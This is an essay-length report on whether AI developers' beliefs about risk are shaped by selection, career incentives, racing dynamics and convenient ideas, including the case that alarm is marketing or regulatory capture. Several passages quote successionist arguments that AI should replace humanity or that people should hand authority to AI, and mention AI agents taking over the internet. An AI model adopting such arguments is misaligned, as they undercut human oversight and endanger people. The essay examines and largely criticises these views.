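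Benoît and Dubra (2011) argue in *Apparent Overconfidence* that most people in a field can think they are better than average even if they all reason perfectly from their evidence, so this pattern alone can't establish overconfidence. Suppose half of all AI companies are careful, with a 5% chance of a serious accident each year, and half are careless, with a 35% chance. Nobody knows which kind they work for. After a year, 80% of companies have had no accident, and their staff can correctly conclude that there is a 59% chance their own company is a careful one. Staff at four companies in five would then think their employer safer than most, and none of them would have made a mistake.

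Van den Steen calls the people in his model "rational", but it is less clear how reassuring that is. They start with different priors, the beliefs they held before seeing the evidence, and each reasons consistently from there. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that rational people cannot disagree if they share the same priors and know each other's conclusions. Van den Steen's people can disagree because their priors differ. If a developer and a critic disagree for that reason, neither has reasoned badly, but at least one of them started with a mistaken prior, and they cannot work out which one just by reasoning consistently.

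### How companies fill with people who agree

In a later paper, *On the Origin of Shared Beliefs (and Corporate Culture)* (2010), Van den Steen turned from single choices to whole firms and gave two reasons why colleagues come to agree. People prefer to work with others who share their beliefs, because they expect them to make what they regard as the right decisions. Colleagues also share experiences and learn the same lessons from them. A manager who thinks careful testing matters more than speed, or the reverse, has a practical reason to hire people who agree, even without vanity or a dislike of dissent.

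Jackson and Chung (2008), in *The People Make the Place Complicated*, summarise a similar view from psychology, Benjamin Schneider's attraction-selection-attrition account. It holds that organisations attract people like those already there, hire those who resemble them most, and lose those who don't fit. Schneider thought that people's attributes were "the fundamental determinants of organizational behavior". According to Jackson, Brett and colleagues, he meant to correct a field that explained almost everything people did at work by their circumstances. The case against AI developers' judgement also tends to emphasise circumstances, such as shares and office culture.

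The account is well known but has had little testing. In 1991, Jackson, Brett and colleagues studied 93 top management teams at American banks and financial holding companies and found some evidence that similar executives clustered together. Tests of the separate steps have found less support. *Do People Make the Place?* tested attraction by asking people with job offers from two organisations to accept one. Those who chose one organisation differed from those who chose the other in their need for achievement, but not in any other need measured. *Reframing Turnover/Personality Research in the Context of the Attraction-Selection-Attrition Hypothesis* tested attrition among managers, professionals and technical staff and found no link between personality similarity and leaving. In 2018, *Do birds of a feather flock, fly, and continue to fly together?* still described critical parts of the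 theory as untested.

Most of this research also concerns personality, which may be only weakly related to a person's estimate of extinction risk. Beliefs about AI probably affect who joins an AI company more than personality does, since the company's purpose is public and many applicants have firm opinions about it, but these studies can't confirm that.

Hiring can quickly change a company's average opinion when the company grows as fast as Anthropic has. More than four in five of its staff at the time of the listing had joined within the previous two years. Suppose, for illustration, that the early staff put the risk of catastrophe at 25% and the later arrivals put it at 10%. The company's average would fall from 25% to about 13% without anyone changing their mind. Senior staff would also be the most worried, as Samuel Marks believes they are. Recruitment could therefore produce both a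 falling average and a worried leadership.

### Investors and philosophers

Founders of AI companies need enormous sums, so investors help decide whose beliefs get acted on. In an influential 1977 economic model by Hayne Leland and David Pyle, founders know more about their projects than investors do, so investors take the share of a company that a founder keeps as a sign of its worth. *Entrepreneurial Optimism and the Market for New Issues* (2015) points out that this works only if founders judge their own projects accurately. A founder who sincerely overrates a project will also want to keep a large share, and an investor may not be able to tell that founder from one whose confidence is justified. The argument is theoretical and does not establish how often investors in AI have made this mistake.

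An investor who is impressed by a pitch may not learn much from how similar-looking ventures did. Those ventures got started only because they impressed someone enough to fund them, perhaps for reasons this investor can't see. A pitch that has impressed nobody else will tend to do worse than their record suggests.

Optimists may also end up ahead of their rivals. *Optimism and timing of market entry* (Alvim and Pires, 2017) models firms that are unsure how much demand there will be for a product. Those with optimistic beliefs become the market leaders, even though every firm reasons rationally from what it knows. The optimists about AI were right about demand, as Anthropic's valuation shows. But people who expected AI to be powerful and profitable brought their other beliefs with them, including beliefs about whether anyone could control it. The market has hardly tested those beliefs about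 control, though it has thoroughly tested the expectation of power and profit.

Philosophy of religion seems to select its specialists for their conclusions. In a 2009 survey of professional philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers, about 15% of respondents accepted or leaned towards belief in God, compared with roughly 70% of specialists in the philosophy of religion. The likelier explanation is that religious students find the subject more worthwhile than atheists do, though studying the arguments closely may convert people. Few atheists regard the specialists' verdict as a strong reason to believe. Anyone who discounts that verdict because of selection should presumably apply a similar discount to AI developers who say the risk is acceptable, and to critics who made AI risk their career because they were already afraid of it.

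This kind of selection may also affect the philosophical convictions of AI developers. Someone who finds the idea of machines succeeding humanity absurd is unlikely to write a book about it, so successionists make up a larger share of people who write about the question than of people who have thought about it. Selection may also make belief in moral truths that any intelligent mind would discover more common among people who choose to write about the morals of machines.

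### What selection leaves unexplained

Selection puts optimists inside the companies whether or not they are right. If the project in the worked example had a true value of +1 instead of −1, the groups that built it would put its value at +1.29 on average. They would still overrate it, but they would be right to build it. In both cases, an outsider would see hopeful people building and doubtful people staying away.

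The people who join a field may also know more about it. Lord Kelvin, one of the most eminent physicists alive, declined to join Britain's Aeronautical Society in 1896 because he had no faith in any flight except ballooning. The society had selected its members for believing in flight, and they were right. They had probably also thought harder about it than most engineers. The example is easy to misuse, because nobody in 1896 could know which enthusiasts would succeed, and many of them built machines that never flew. Still, a developer's optimism about what AI will soon be able to do may reflect the knowledge that led them to the field, and discounting it merely because they chose to work there would ignore some of that knowledge.

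The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* goes further and argues that society has gained from people who acted without general consent. Bostrom and colleagues concede much of the history. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret record of the Vietnam War, although most of his peers with access to them presumably thought that leaking them would be wrong. They reply that people may remember the mavericks who succeeded better than those who failed, such as Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859 and started a plague of them. They add that earlier societies may have been so deferential that they benefited from the curse, whereas modern science rewards being first. The historical record is an especially poor guide for AI, because no one would survive to record an experiment that killed everyone.

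The model also assumes that a project's value does not depend on who carries it out. Many AI developers would reject that assumption, because they build mainly in the expectation that they will do it more safely than others would. Two companies deciding whether to build are then estimating different things, so each learns less from the other's refusal. Van den Steen's result fits their situation better. People who compare several AI companies and join the one that seems safest will tend to overrate that company in particular, and staff at every company can overrate their own employer at the same time.

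Amodei, Hubinger and Carlsmith all put the risk of disaster at 10% or more, which is hard to explain if people join AI companies because they think AI is safe. Selection may instead depend on what people believe about the difference they can make. Someone who puts the risk at 50% and thinks Anthropic's safety work reduces it to 49% has a reason to apply, while someone who puts it at 5% and thinks the same work speeds up the race and raises the risk to 6% should stay away. The most frightened people could therefore end up inside the companies, particularly on teams whose job is to find dangers, while calmer people stay outside. The staff would share a belief that their presence helps, which is harder to check than any forecast about a product.

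Selection can't account for a change within one person. In *The Emergence of Similar Personalities in Similar Occupations*, Rossetti (2025) describes two processes that make people in the same line of work alike. People move towards jobs that suit their traits, and their jobs then develop those traits.

Some opinions at AI companies have shifted too quickly for changes in who works there to explain. The four company heads who came to agree in 2026 that development needed to slow were the same people before and after that summer's accidents. Rotblat, too, changed his mind between joining the bomb project and leaving it. Selection can explain why people who change their minds resign and why the colleagues who remain are more alike, but the change itself must have come from something else, such as new evidence, other people's arguments or a stake in the answer.

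## The case that competition spreads convenient ideas

Developers who change their minds have usually heard an argument from someone else. The arguments they hear are a biased sample of those anyone has thought of, because people repeat some and forget others. If people are a little more likely to repeat arguments that make them feel better about their work, those arguments will become common at AI companies even if nobody joins or leaves and nobody reasons especially badly.

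A convenient idea can spread through a field with only a small advantage over its rivals. In a hypothetical field, 1% of people accept a comforting idea and 99% accept a bleaker one. If the ratio of the first group to the second rises by a fifth each month, the two groups will be about equal after 25 months. This calculation doesn't depend on whether the comforting idea is true.

### Stories that ease a builder's conscience

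Successionism, the idea that AI should or will replace humanity, may be spreading because it is convenient. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Kulveit (2025) asks why people would pass the idea on, leaving aside whether it is true. He starts from a theory that the brain constantly predicts what will happen and tries to reduce its errors. Clashing beliefs also produce a kind of error, which people feel as discomfort. When many people share a discomfort, they are receptive to a story that relieves it. Nobody has to design the story, because people constantly recombine old ideas and repeat the combinations that help.

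People who build advanced AI have a lot of discomfort to relieve. Most of them know the basic argument that humans would struggle to control minds much more powerful than their own. They are also bringing such minds closer, and hardly anyone can bear to see themselves as a villain. Kulveit adds the sadness of becoming obsolete, the dread of extinction and the wish to be on the winning side of history. Builders have also learned from centuries of progress that technology makes life better, which conflicts with warnings that this technology might end it. He expects the strain to be greatest among those closest to the work, and to grow as the technology approaches.

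A story that relieved all of this would have to make the builder a hero and promise a good future. Several common beliefs offer partial relief, such as the belief that the good guys should get there first, that safety researchers need to be near the most advanced systems, or that the risk is not so high. Successionism, the view that AI ought to replace humanity, is rarer according to Kulveit, but it offers more complete relief because it implies that a developer who loses control of AI hasn't failed.

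These convenient ideas are mostly built from older ones. Some make humanity seem less worth saving by dwelling on its cruelty or its treatment of other species. Others borrow from campaigns against racism and cruelty to animals to make preferring humans to machines look like bigotry. Still others make the outcome seem inevitable. Three founders of Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate work, wrote that the only real choice was "whether to hasten this technological revolution ourselves, or to wait for others". Kulveit also sees echoes of Italian Futurism, an early twentieth-century movement that celebrated speed and violence. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, paraphrases the movement's founder, Filippo Marinetti, who later co-wrote the Fascist Manifesto.

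AI systems may now spread such ideas themselves. A chatbot persona that claims to be conscious can win a user's sympathy, and the user may publish its words, which helps similar personas appear elsewhere. AI companies counteract this because they want their products to seem harmless, and they often instruct them to deny being conscious. Kulveit is unsure of the overall effect, but expects it to help ideas about AI consciousness and AI rights spread.

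His account predicts that successionism is most common among the people nearest to the most advanced AI. Selection predicts the same thing, because people who already like the idea have more reason to go into AI. Separating the two explanations would require finding developers who took up successionism after they started working in AI.

### Successionists in their own words

Successionists think they are following an argument, and some held their view long before it could ease anyone's conscience about a product. The roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Kulveit quotes, was less alarmed than others because he saw future machines as "mind children", "ourselves in more potent form". Richard Sutton, who won a Turing Award for work on how machines learn from reward, makes a similar comparison: "We don't treat our children as machines that must be controlled." He thinks we will guide AI and then let it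 become its own being, as parents do with children.

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, has written that "if it's dumb apes forever thats a dumbass ending for earth life". Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports the fuller case he made at a symposium he organised in New York in September 2025. He argued that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and that humanity is carrying it for now. AI, he said, might carry it much further and might experience kinds of bliss and moral value that people cannot imagine. He therefore thought it silly to "tie all of our moral aspirations eternally to 23 chromosomes".

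Many people who are not successionists would accept the first step, that conscious experience matters whatever body it occurs in. The second step is a guess, since nobody knows whether an AI can be conscious. Even if it can, humans would not have to disappear, because both kinds of mind could coexist. Kulveit thinks that successionists often defend the modest claim that some kind of succession might be good one day, then argue as if they had shown that the kind likely to happen soon would be good. He adds that most people want their children to inherit the future, so a succession soon would require force or trickery.

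Staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's xAI attended the symposium, as did people from think tanks that influence American AI policy. Over drinks afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company told the Vox reporter that "on the cosmic level" he was okay with no humans surviving. He said the human spirit would live on in AI systems because they learn from human writing.

The idea also has wealthy supporters. In 2015 Google's co-founder Larry Page accused Musk of "speciesism" for objecting to digital minds taking over. In 2022 the physicist Guillaume Verdon founded effective accelerationism, a movement that aims to help the universe produce ever more intelligent systems. In his words, it "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, put the movement's abbreviation in his social media profile and invested in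 Verdon's company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, once told Verdon "you cannot outaccelerate me", though that sounds more like a boast than a statement of belief.

Vox concluded that successionism is not a fringe view. The evidence shows that some people at leading AI companies hold it, but doesn't show that the view is common there. The symposium was by invitation only, and its guests included transhumanists, who want to enhance humanity and keep some version of it going. One speaker, the former congressman Brad Carson, said AI should remain a tool. Faggella told him he was in "probably the only room in the country" where most people would disagree.

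### Why an idea spreads and whether it is true

Kulveit believes that successionism is false and dangerous, and critics of his essay suspect that this is why he looked for a psychological cause. People have long accused their opponents of believing what suits them, and evolutionary terms can make the charge sound scientific without making it easier to test. A similar explanation could be given for the other side's beliefs. The economist Tyler Cowen has suggested that people are drawn to warnings about AI partly because they enjoy having a secret, enormously important insight. If such explanations discredited a belief, they would discredit nearly all beliefs, including Kulveit's.

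Kulveit replied that plenty of ideas spread because they are useful or true. Drivers everywhere accept that they should stop at red lights, for example, and discomfort isn't needed to explain why. But successionism, he argued, doesn't help anyone predict events, make things or cooperate. Its ingredients also seem too weak to explain its spread, since misanthropy is unattractive and few people yet extend moral concern to AI. He thinks questions about ultimate value are so hard that a clever person can find profound-sounding reasons for almost any answer, and so tends to find them for the answer that suits their other beliefs. Almost no philosophers endorse the forms of successionism he describes, he said, and those who examine them find plain mistakes. He granted that the spread of beliefs about AI risk is a strange case too.

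The last part of that reply depends on the arguments for successionism being bad, which an account of how they spread cannot establish. The account can reduce how much weight anyone should give to the idea's popularity. Suppose a reader thinks an idea has a 10% chance of being true and then learns that it has become popular among experts. If 40% of true ideas of that kind become popular and only 5% of false ones do, the reader should raise the estimate to 47%. If ideas of that kind are so comforting that 66% of true ones and 60% of false ones become popular, the estimate should still rise, but only to 11%.

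A debunking argument undermines a belief by explaining its origin. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad discuss the version based on natural selection, which may have shaped some human values in ways that make them untrustworthy. They think anyone trying to align AI has to deal with this problem, because an AI that faithfully served human preferences could still cause a catastrophe if those preferences were bad. A successionist could use the same argument against Kulveit, since evolution would have given people a strong attachment to their own descendants whether or not human survival had any special importance. Each side can therefore explain away the other's conviction, and they still have to argue about what is valuable.

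### When the race belief is sound

Far more developers appeal to the race belief, that others will build the technology if they don't. This belief can be correct, and a simple calculation shows when it is. The table gives hypothetical probabilities of catastrophe for a company that has one rival and thinks it is the safer of the two.

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The company holds back | 5% | 30% |
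| The company races | 20% | 25% |

Let b be the probability that the rival races. If the company holds back, the risk in per cent is 5(1 − b) + 30b, and if it races, the risk is 20(1 − b) + 25b. The two are equal when b is 75%. A company that puts b at 70% should hold back, but one that puts it at 80% should race, because racing then gives a risk of 24% and holding back gives 25%.

Racing is therefore the better choice only if the rival is willing and able to build the technology and very likely to continue even if the company stops. The company must also be enough safer than its rival to offset the added risk from haste. If haste raised the risk from 25% to 30% when both race, racing would never be the better choice, however determined the rival was. The calculation also assumes that the two cannot agree to stop, even though stopping together would lower the risk to 5%.

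The belief can also be self-fulfilling. If both companies face these numbers and each puts b at 80%, both will race, confirming each other's fears and leaving them with a risk of 25%. If each puts b at 70%, both will hold back, and each will find the other more trustworthy than it expected. Honest people could easily differ by ten percentage points about a rival's intentions, so a slight wish to carry on could determine whether the companies race. Fear could have the same effect even without a financial motive.

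A company founded to develop AI more safely also becomes a rival that other companies have to take into account. Musk co-founded OpenAI at the end of 2015, a few months after his quarrel with Page, partly as a counterweight to Google. Some of OpenAI's staff later left to found Anthropic, and OpenAI now has to keep up with it.

By September 2026, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), many executives thought they could not safely slow down alone and were asking governments, rivals and outside institutions to restrain the whole field. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who has taken in the stakes. One would expect these views from people who believe the table's numbers and put b above 75%. But the views are also easy to express while no such restraint exists, and a company that intends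 to race regardless could express them too.

### Racing against programmes that barely existed

Haydn Belfield, who studies catastrophic risks, uses two episodes from the history of nuclear weapons to show how able and decent people can wrongly believe they are in a race. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret for six years because he feared what governments would do with it. In August 1939 he and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt urging an American effort. German scientists had been the first to split a heavy atom, and Szilard thought Hitler might get the bomb first.

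Germany gave up trying to build an atomic bomb in June 1942. Its physicists and its armaments minister, Albert Speer, thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the country needed the materials and workers elsewhere. The American programme had only recently begun to receive serious money. In its peak year it received 0.4% of American national income, although it had no competitor. Belfield thinks the programme may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade.

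When Rotblat left the Los Alamos bomb project in late 1944, the authorities threatened to deport him if he told his colleagues why, according to Daniel Ellsberg. But other scientists there could also have learned that there was no German bomb to deter, and none of them followed him, though many had said they joined only because of Germany. By then they had spent years on the problem and were close to solving it, so the belief that they were racing Germany seems to have mattered more for starting the work than for continuing it.

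Ellsberg took part in the second episode as a young analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched the first satellite, and an official American report warned of a "missile gap". The Air Force and the CIA expected several hundred Soviet missiles, possibly as early as 1959. Such a force could have destroyed most American bombers on the ground. The United States hurried to build its own missiles, and in 1961 a new intelligence estimate found that the Soviet Union had four, while the United States had about forty. Nikita Khrushchev had lied when he claimed that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages".

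Greed explains very little of this. RAND paid Ellsberg as much as his father had ever earned, and his former adviser at Harvard accused him of selling out. Ellsberg answered that he would gladly have worked there for nothing, and he seems to have meant it. He worked seventy-hour weeks and did not join the generous pension scheme because he doubted he would live to collect. As he remembered it, a stronger attraction than the salary was the company of brilliant people who believed they alone understood the danger and might prevent it.

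Secrecy helped the mistaken belief in a missile gap last. Army and Navy analysts doubted the gap, but their superiors gave the doubts little weight, and officials classified the 1961 estimate above top secret. Ellsberg later thought his access to secret intelligence had misled him, because it made him trust figures that outsiders could not check. AI developers also know things about their own and their rivals' systems that they cannot discuss, and may feel the same confidence.

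Belfield's cases are limited evidence because he chose ones where the belief was wrong, so they don't show how often it is wrong. He also mentions an error in the other direction, when American officials thought the Soviet Union would need ten years to build an atomic bomb and it needed four. He doesn't blame the first atomic scientists, who were arguably right to act on what they knew in 1939. A developer in 2026 knows that rival AI companies exist, because they all sell their products. But the developer can't be sure what those rivals would do if one of them stopped, or what secretive foreign programmes intend, which is what Belfield expected people to get wrong.

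### Confident answers to unsolved questions

Developers also need beliefs about what a good future would be, and they can't check these the way a country can count a rival's missiles. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital currency, thinks that people who work on AI alignment are far too sure of their metaethics. In *Please, Don't Roll Your Own Metaethics* (2025), he compares them with amateur cryptographers. As an intern, he had to test a random number generator that a confident colleague in another department had designed for a product. He broke it quickly, although he had no experience of attacking such systems. Cryptographers see this so often that they tell everyone to use established methods, which many experts have tried and failed to break.

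Philosophy has no equivalent of a successful attack, because a theory's author can accept a strange implication that a critic points out, and some people admire that as rigour. Philosophy also has no established methods to fall back on. Dai infers that the many people who hold firm and incompatible positions can't all be entitled to their confidence. He objects to building powerful systems that depend on new ideas about metaethics, but not to the ideas themselves.

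An AI's design can depend on such ideas without its designers noticing. If there are moral truths independent of what anyone thinks, perhaps a developer should build an AI that looks for and follows them, but that AI could be disastrous if there are none. Some philosophers think that moral statements express attitudes and so can't be true or false. On Dai's reading of that view, people can't be mistaken about their values, and an AI doesn't need to help them think. He suspects that many alignment researchers have in effect assumed this, because they pay little attention to how people should work out what they value.

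In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai traces some of the confidence to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did more than anyone to found the field. Early researchers adopted his beliefs that metaethics was solved, that academic philosophers were bad at their jobs, and that the remaining problems were not especially hard. They also adopted his plan to race to build a friendly AI before someone else built an unfriendly one, a plan Yudkowsky now opposes. Dai admits he may not have argued hard enough against these beliefs because he benefited from them. He was already interested in decision theory, the study of rational choice, and Yudkowsky's views made it seem central to human survival.

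The desire for status may keep convenient beliefs in place. Dai worries that efforts to solve the philosophical problems of AI will create a group whose identity, income and status depend on having solutions, and who will resist the conclusion that nobody can solve the problems in time. Dai also thinks that morality is in large part a competition for status, and that people rarely admit this because admitting it would lower their status. Researchers face a milder version of this pressure when they choose what to work on. An Oxford philosopher who divides his time between analysing AI progress and studying the long-term future told Dai that studying the long-term future is probably more important, but that there is more demand for analysis of AI progress and it is easier to show results there.

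If Dai is right, AI companies should seek criticism from philosophers, and he thinks they hardly do. He has compared them to a company trying to build a fusion reactor with engineers but no physicists, and said that the only professional philosopher he knew of on their staff was Amanda Askell at Anthropic. That count was too low. Another philosopher who works on AI safety told him that Anthropic had at least a few, and Carlsmith, who now works there, also trained in philosophy. But Dai's point about review stands even if the companies hire many more philosophers, because employees are not outside reviewers.

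Some alignment researchers think Dai asks for too much. One replied that theoretical computer science has made old philosophical problems tractable, and that people who doubt every half-formed idea never make progress. Others expect to build AI that follows instructions and has no moral views of its own to act on, and then to use it to lay out the arguments on each question. Dai answers that philosophers who have read all the same arguments still reach different conclusions, so laying them out better may not settle anything, and that busy people will be tempted to let the AI decide. His view of philosophy is convenient for him, since it supports the long pause in AI development that he prefers. He has acknowledged that his community gives status to people who point out that others have not been sceptical enough.

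Moral realism, the view that there are moral truths whatever anyone thinks, would be convenient for a developer who expects a very intelligent AI to act on those truths. David Dalrymple, who until recently ran a British government programme to build AI with mathematical guarantees of safety, has moved towards moral realism. The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, an interview with him, covers this change and his lowering of his estimate of the probability of doom to 5%. Good arguments could have produced both changes, but so could the relief of finding a reason for hope, which he could have wanted even without shares in an AI company.

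### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026 the heads of several AI companies publicly argued about whether people should ever hand decisions to superintelligent AI. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Earlier that month, Altman had said that offering people a cure for cancer in exchange for losing "all agency and control and voice in the future" was "a terrible sales pitch". Both quotations appear in The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*.

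Three days after Wang's post, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) presented such remarks as a response to Anthropic. Yeni Şafak's summary of the report, *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, cited unnamed sources as saying that some Anthropic employees close to Amodei believed humans would and should safely hand over authority instead of fighting to keep it. An Anthropic spokesperson disputed this, saying that Amodei had consistently supported human oversight and that the company trains its Claude models to preserve human control.

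Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces much of his reply. He wrote that defenders of autocracy have claimed for millennia that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy, and that even if they were right, nobody should give up self-determination for efficiency. He thought this argument "applies word for word against governance by AI". He also accused his critics of confusing government by AI with the automation of particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug.

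The Straits Times set Amodei's reply beside two of his earlier remarks. In February 2026 he said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI, which fits his distinction between tasks and government. In late 2024 he forecast that AIs would become "the leaders" and give orders to people as well as to one another. That fits the distinction less well, although predicting this is not the same as recommending it. Amodei's reply doesn't show what his employees believe, and the report concerned them as much as him. Even the view it attributed to them is not successionism, because people could hand authority to AI in the hope of living better under it.

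Amodei thought some of his rivals were insincere. He complained of chief executives who repeat that AI should be "just a tool" while selling products much like everyone else's. CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines* quotes him calling this "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, reported that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with Amodei. The rivals had a commercial reason to speak up because, according to Yeni Şafak, they privately worried that talk of ceding control was making politicians more hostile to the industry. Amodei also had a commercial reason, since his company had listed its shares only a week before. Support for human control is the popular position, so all of them would probably have expressed it whatever they believed.

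Their differences may be easier to see in what they are willing to automate. Amodei said that AI systems that build their own successors might need limits, but he did not say where the limits should be. He also said that Anthropic did not expect it to be safe for Claude to build its successors without people. Anthropic stated in the filing for its share sale that each version of Claude speeds up work on the next, and that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September.

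## The dispute over whether warnings are the biased belief

Many critics suspect the opposite bias, that self-interest leads AI developers to exaggerate the danger. The suspicion spread after 12 September 2026, when Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down, two months before Anthropic sold shares to the public. Altman and Musk agreed with him within days.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei proposed three steps. AI companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with much the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way. Democratic governments would also seek a deal with authoritarian ones. Amodei knew the proposal might look suspect, since people had already accused Anthropic of hype and regulatory capture when it supported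 regulation.

### How alarm could pay

A warning about a product's power also advertises the product. The physician Prasad pointed out in *Is there a ‘10%’ chance AI kills us all* that people who believe AI could wipe out humanity will more readily believe that it can give medical advice as well as their doctor. Serazio (2026) made a similar case in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. The left-wing technology critic Paris Marx (2026) argued in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* that tales of rogue AI win press coverage and impress investors, while the greater threat is the environmental damage AI companies do.

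Michael Burry, the investor who predicted the American housing crash, called the push to slow down "self-serving". According to Tom's Guide's *The guy who predicted the housing crisis is calling B.S*, he thinks it makes OpenAI's and Anthropic's technology look extraordinarily powerful and gives the companies more time against Chinese and open-source rivals that are catching up.

Admitting a danger can also make a company seem honest. The Straits Times column *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* cites research going back to the 1940s, which found that speakers who concede weaknesses are more persuasive, especially to educated or sceptical people. The column's main example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI held back in 2019 because it was supposedly too dangerous to release. OpenAI later released it, and the only visible effect was more curiosity about the company.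 In April 2026 Anthropic likewise restricted its Mythos model to a few vetted companies, though the columnist found Anthropic's evidence unsettling because Mythos had discovered previously unknown flaws in several operating systems.

Talk of extinction may also draw attention away from harms that companies would have to pay for. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) observed that the risk of superintelligence costs companies nothing in the near term. Their profits are safe if AI stays controllable, and if it doesn't, nobody will be left to care about profits. Safety research also lets companies look responsible. This argument fits vague warnings about the distant future better than it fits Amodei's essay, in which he warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the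 internet within 6 to 12 months and asked governments to intervene now.

### Rules that suit the leaders

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the officials or rules meant to restrain it. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines for 40 years and never approved a new major carrier. AI regulation might similarly protect today's leading companies, because an audit costs much the same whatever the size of the company. If an audit cost $20 million, Anthropic, whose revenue passed $11.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, would take in that much in about four hours. A start-up with revenue of $40 million a year would need six months. The philosopher LaBossiere (2026), in *Will AI Kill Us All?*, likewise thought that scaring the government could create barriers that only well-funded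 companies can overcome.

In October 2025, David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, accused Anthropic of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, called the attack perplexing and replied that simple rules could include thresholds to protect start-ups (The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

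Thresholds would address the concern about start-ups, but not every worry about competition. According to Townhall, the most exposed company is Meta, which publishes models that anyone can download. Meta made more than $60 billion in profit in 2025, so the price of an audit would hardly hurt it. A rule that let officials block a release could hurt it more, because a company can't take back a model that people have already downloaded. Amodei's second essay, of 30 November, proposed roughly this power, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary. But the proposal would also let officials block training and internal use, which would restrict Anthropic as much as anyone.

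After Amodei's September essay, Sacks told him and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down, since their two companies were the frontier and needed nobody's permission. He said they should stop pretending that slowing down required suspending competition law "so you can form a cartel" (Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026)). If Anthropic and OpenAI lead by a wide margin, they could use some of that lead to slow down without their rivals. The argument is weaker if rivals are only months behind, and Townhall itself puts the best open models about four months behind the best closed ones.

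Sacks also suggested that AI companies have selfish reasons to be cautious. A company whose AI enables a damaging cyberattack could face enormous lawsuits, and customers dislike products that behave unpredictably. If he is right, a company could slow down out of self-interest without exaggerating the danger.

The choice of evaluators is a more specific concern. Amodei named METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and Sacks alleged that it was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* repeats the allegation but notes that METR says it takes no money from AI companies. It also reports that Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. A contract that large gives an evaluator a reason to please its client, which would tend to produce reassurance instead of alarm.

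### People whose work depends on the danger

Many people outside the companies also have something to lose if AI turns out to be safe. A non-profit that exists to warn of extinction would probably lose most of its donors if it concluded that the risk was tiny. Researchers who have spent ten years on alignment would have worked on a minor problem, and funders would have to justify what they had spent. The sums are large for such a young field: according to Loi and colleagues, Open Philanthropy alone had put $336 million into AI safety research focused on alignment.

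Advocates may soon depend financially on the industry they warn about. In *The Flood*, Leicht predicted in July 2026 that employees of AI companies would spend some of their new wealth on AI safety politics, where only a handful of organisations could use it. Such an organisation would do best if donors thought AI extremely dangerous while the shares of AI companies kept rising. This could affect its staff without any planning on their part, because the organisations most alarmed by the danger would tend to raise the most money and hire the most people.

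A sense of purpose may matter more than income. One mathematician who gave up plans to work on AI safety later attributed their earlier belief in the danger partly to a wish for cosmic significance. Mathematics and computing already offered money, respect and enjoyable work, but if AI threatened the whole human future, the same skills might also determine whether the universe would be full of happiness or empty. People can want to be needed so badly that they want an emergency, though wishful thinking about catastrophe is harder to recognise than wishful thinking about salvation.

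People who leave AI companies to speak out can also gain from it. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* lists podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with campaign groups, but adds that these rewards don't make the warnings false. But when Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although refusing could have cost him about $2 million in equity. Zvi's *AI #195* says that Coxon has pledged to donate his equity. Such sacrifices make greed an unlikely explanation for their warnings, though they can also earn admiration.

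For most people with the right skills, financial incentives still favour optimism. A machine-learning researcher at a safety non-profit could usually earn more at an AI company, and would become far richer if the company did well. These incentives are weaker for people whose main skill is arguing that AI is dangerous. Many of the most worried people also love technology and would be delighted to learn that AI is safe, because they expect safe AI to cure diseases that may otherwise kill them or their families.

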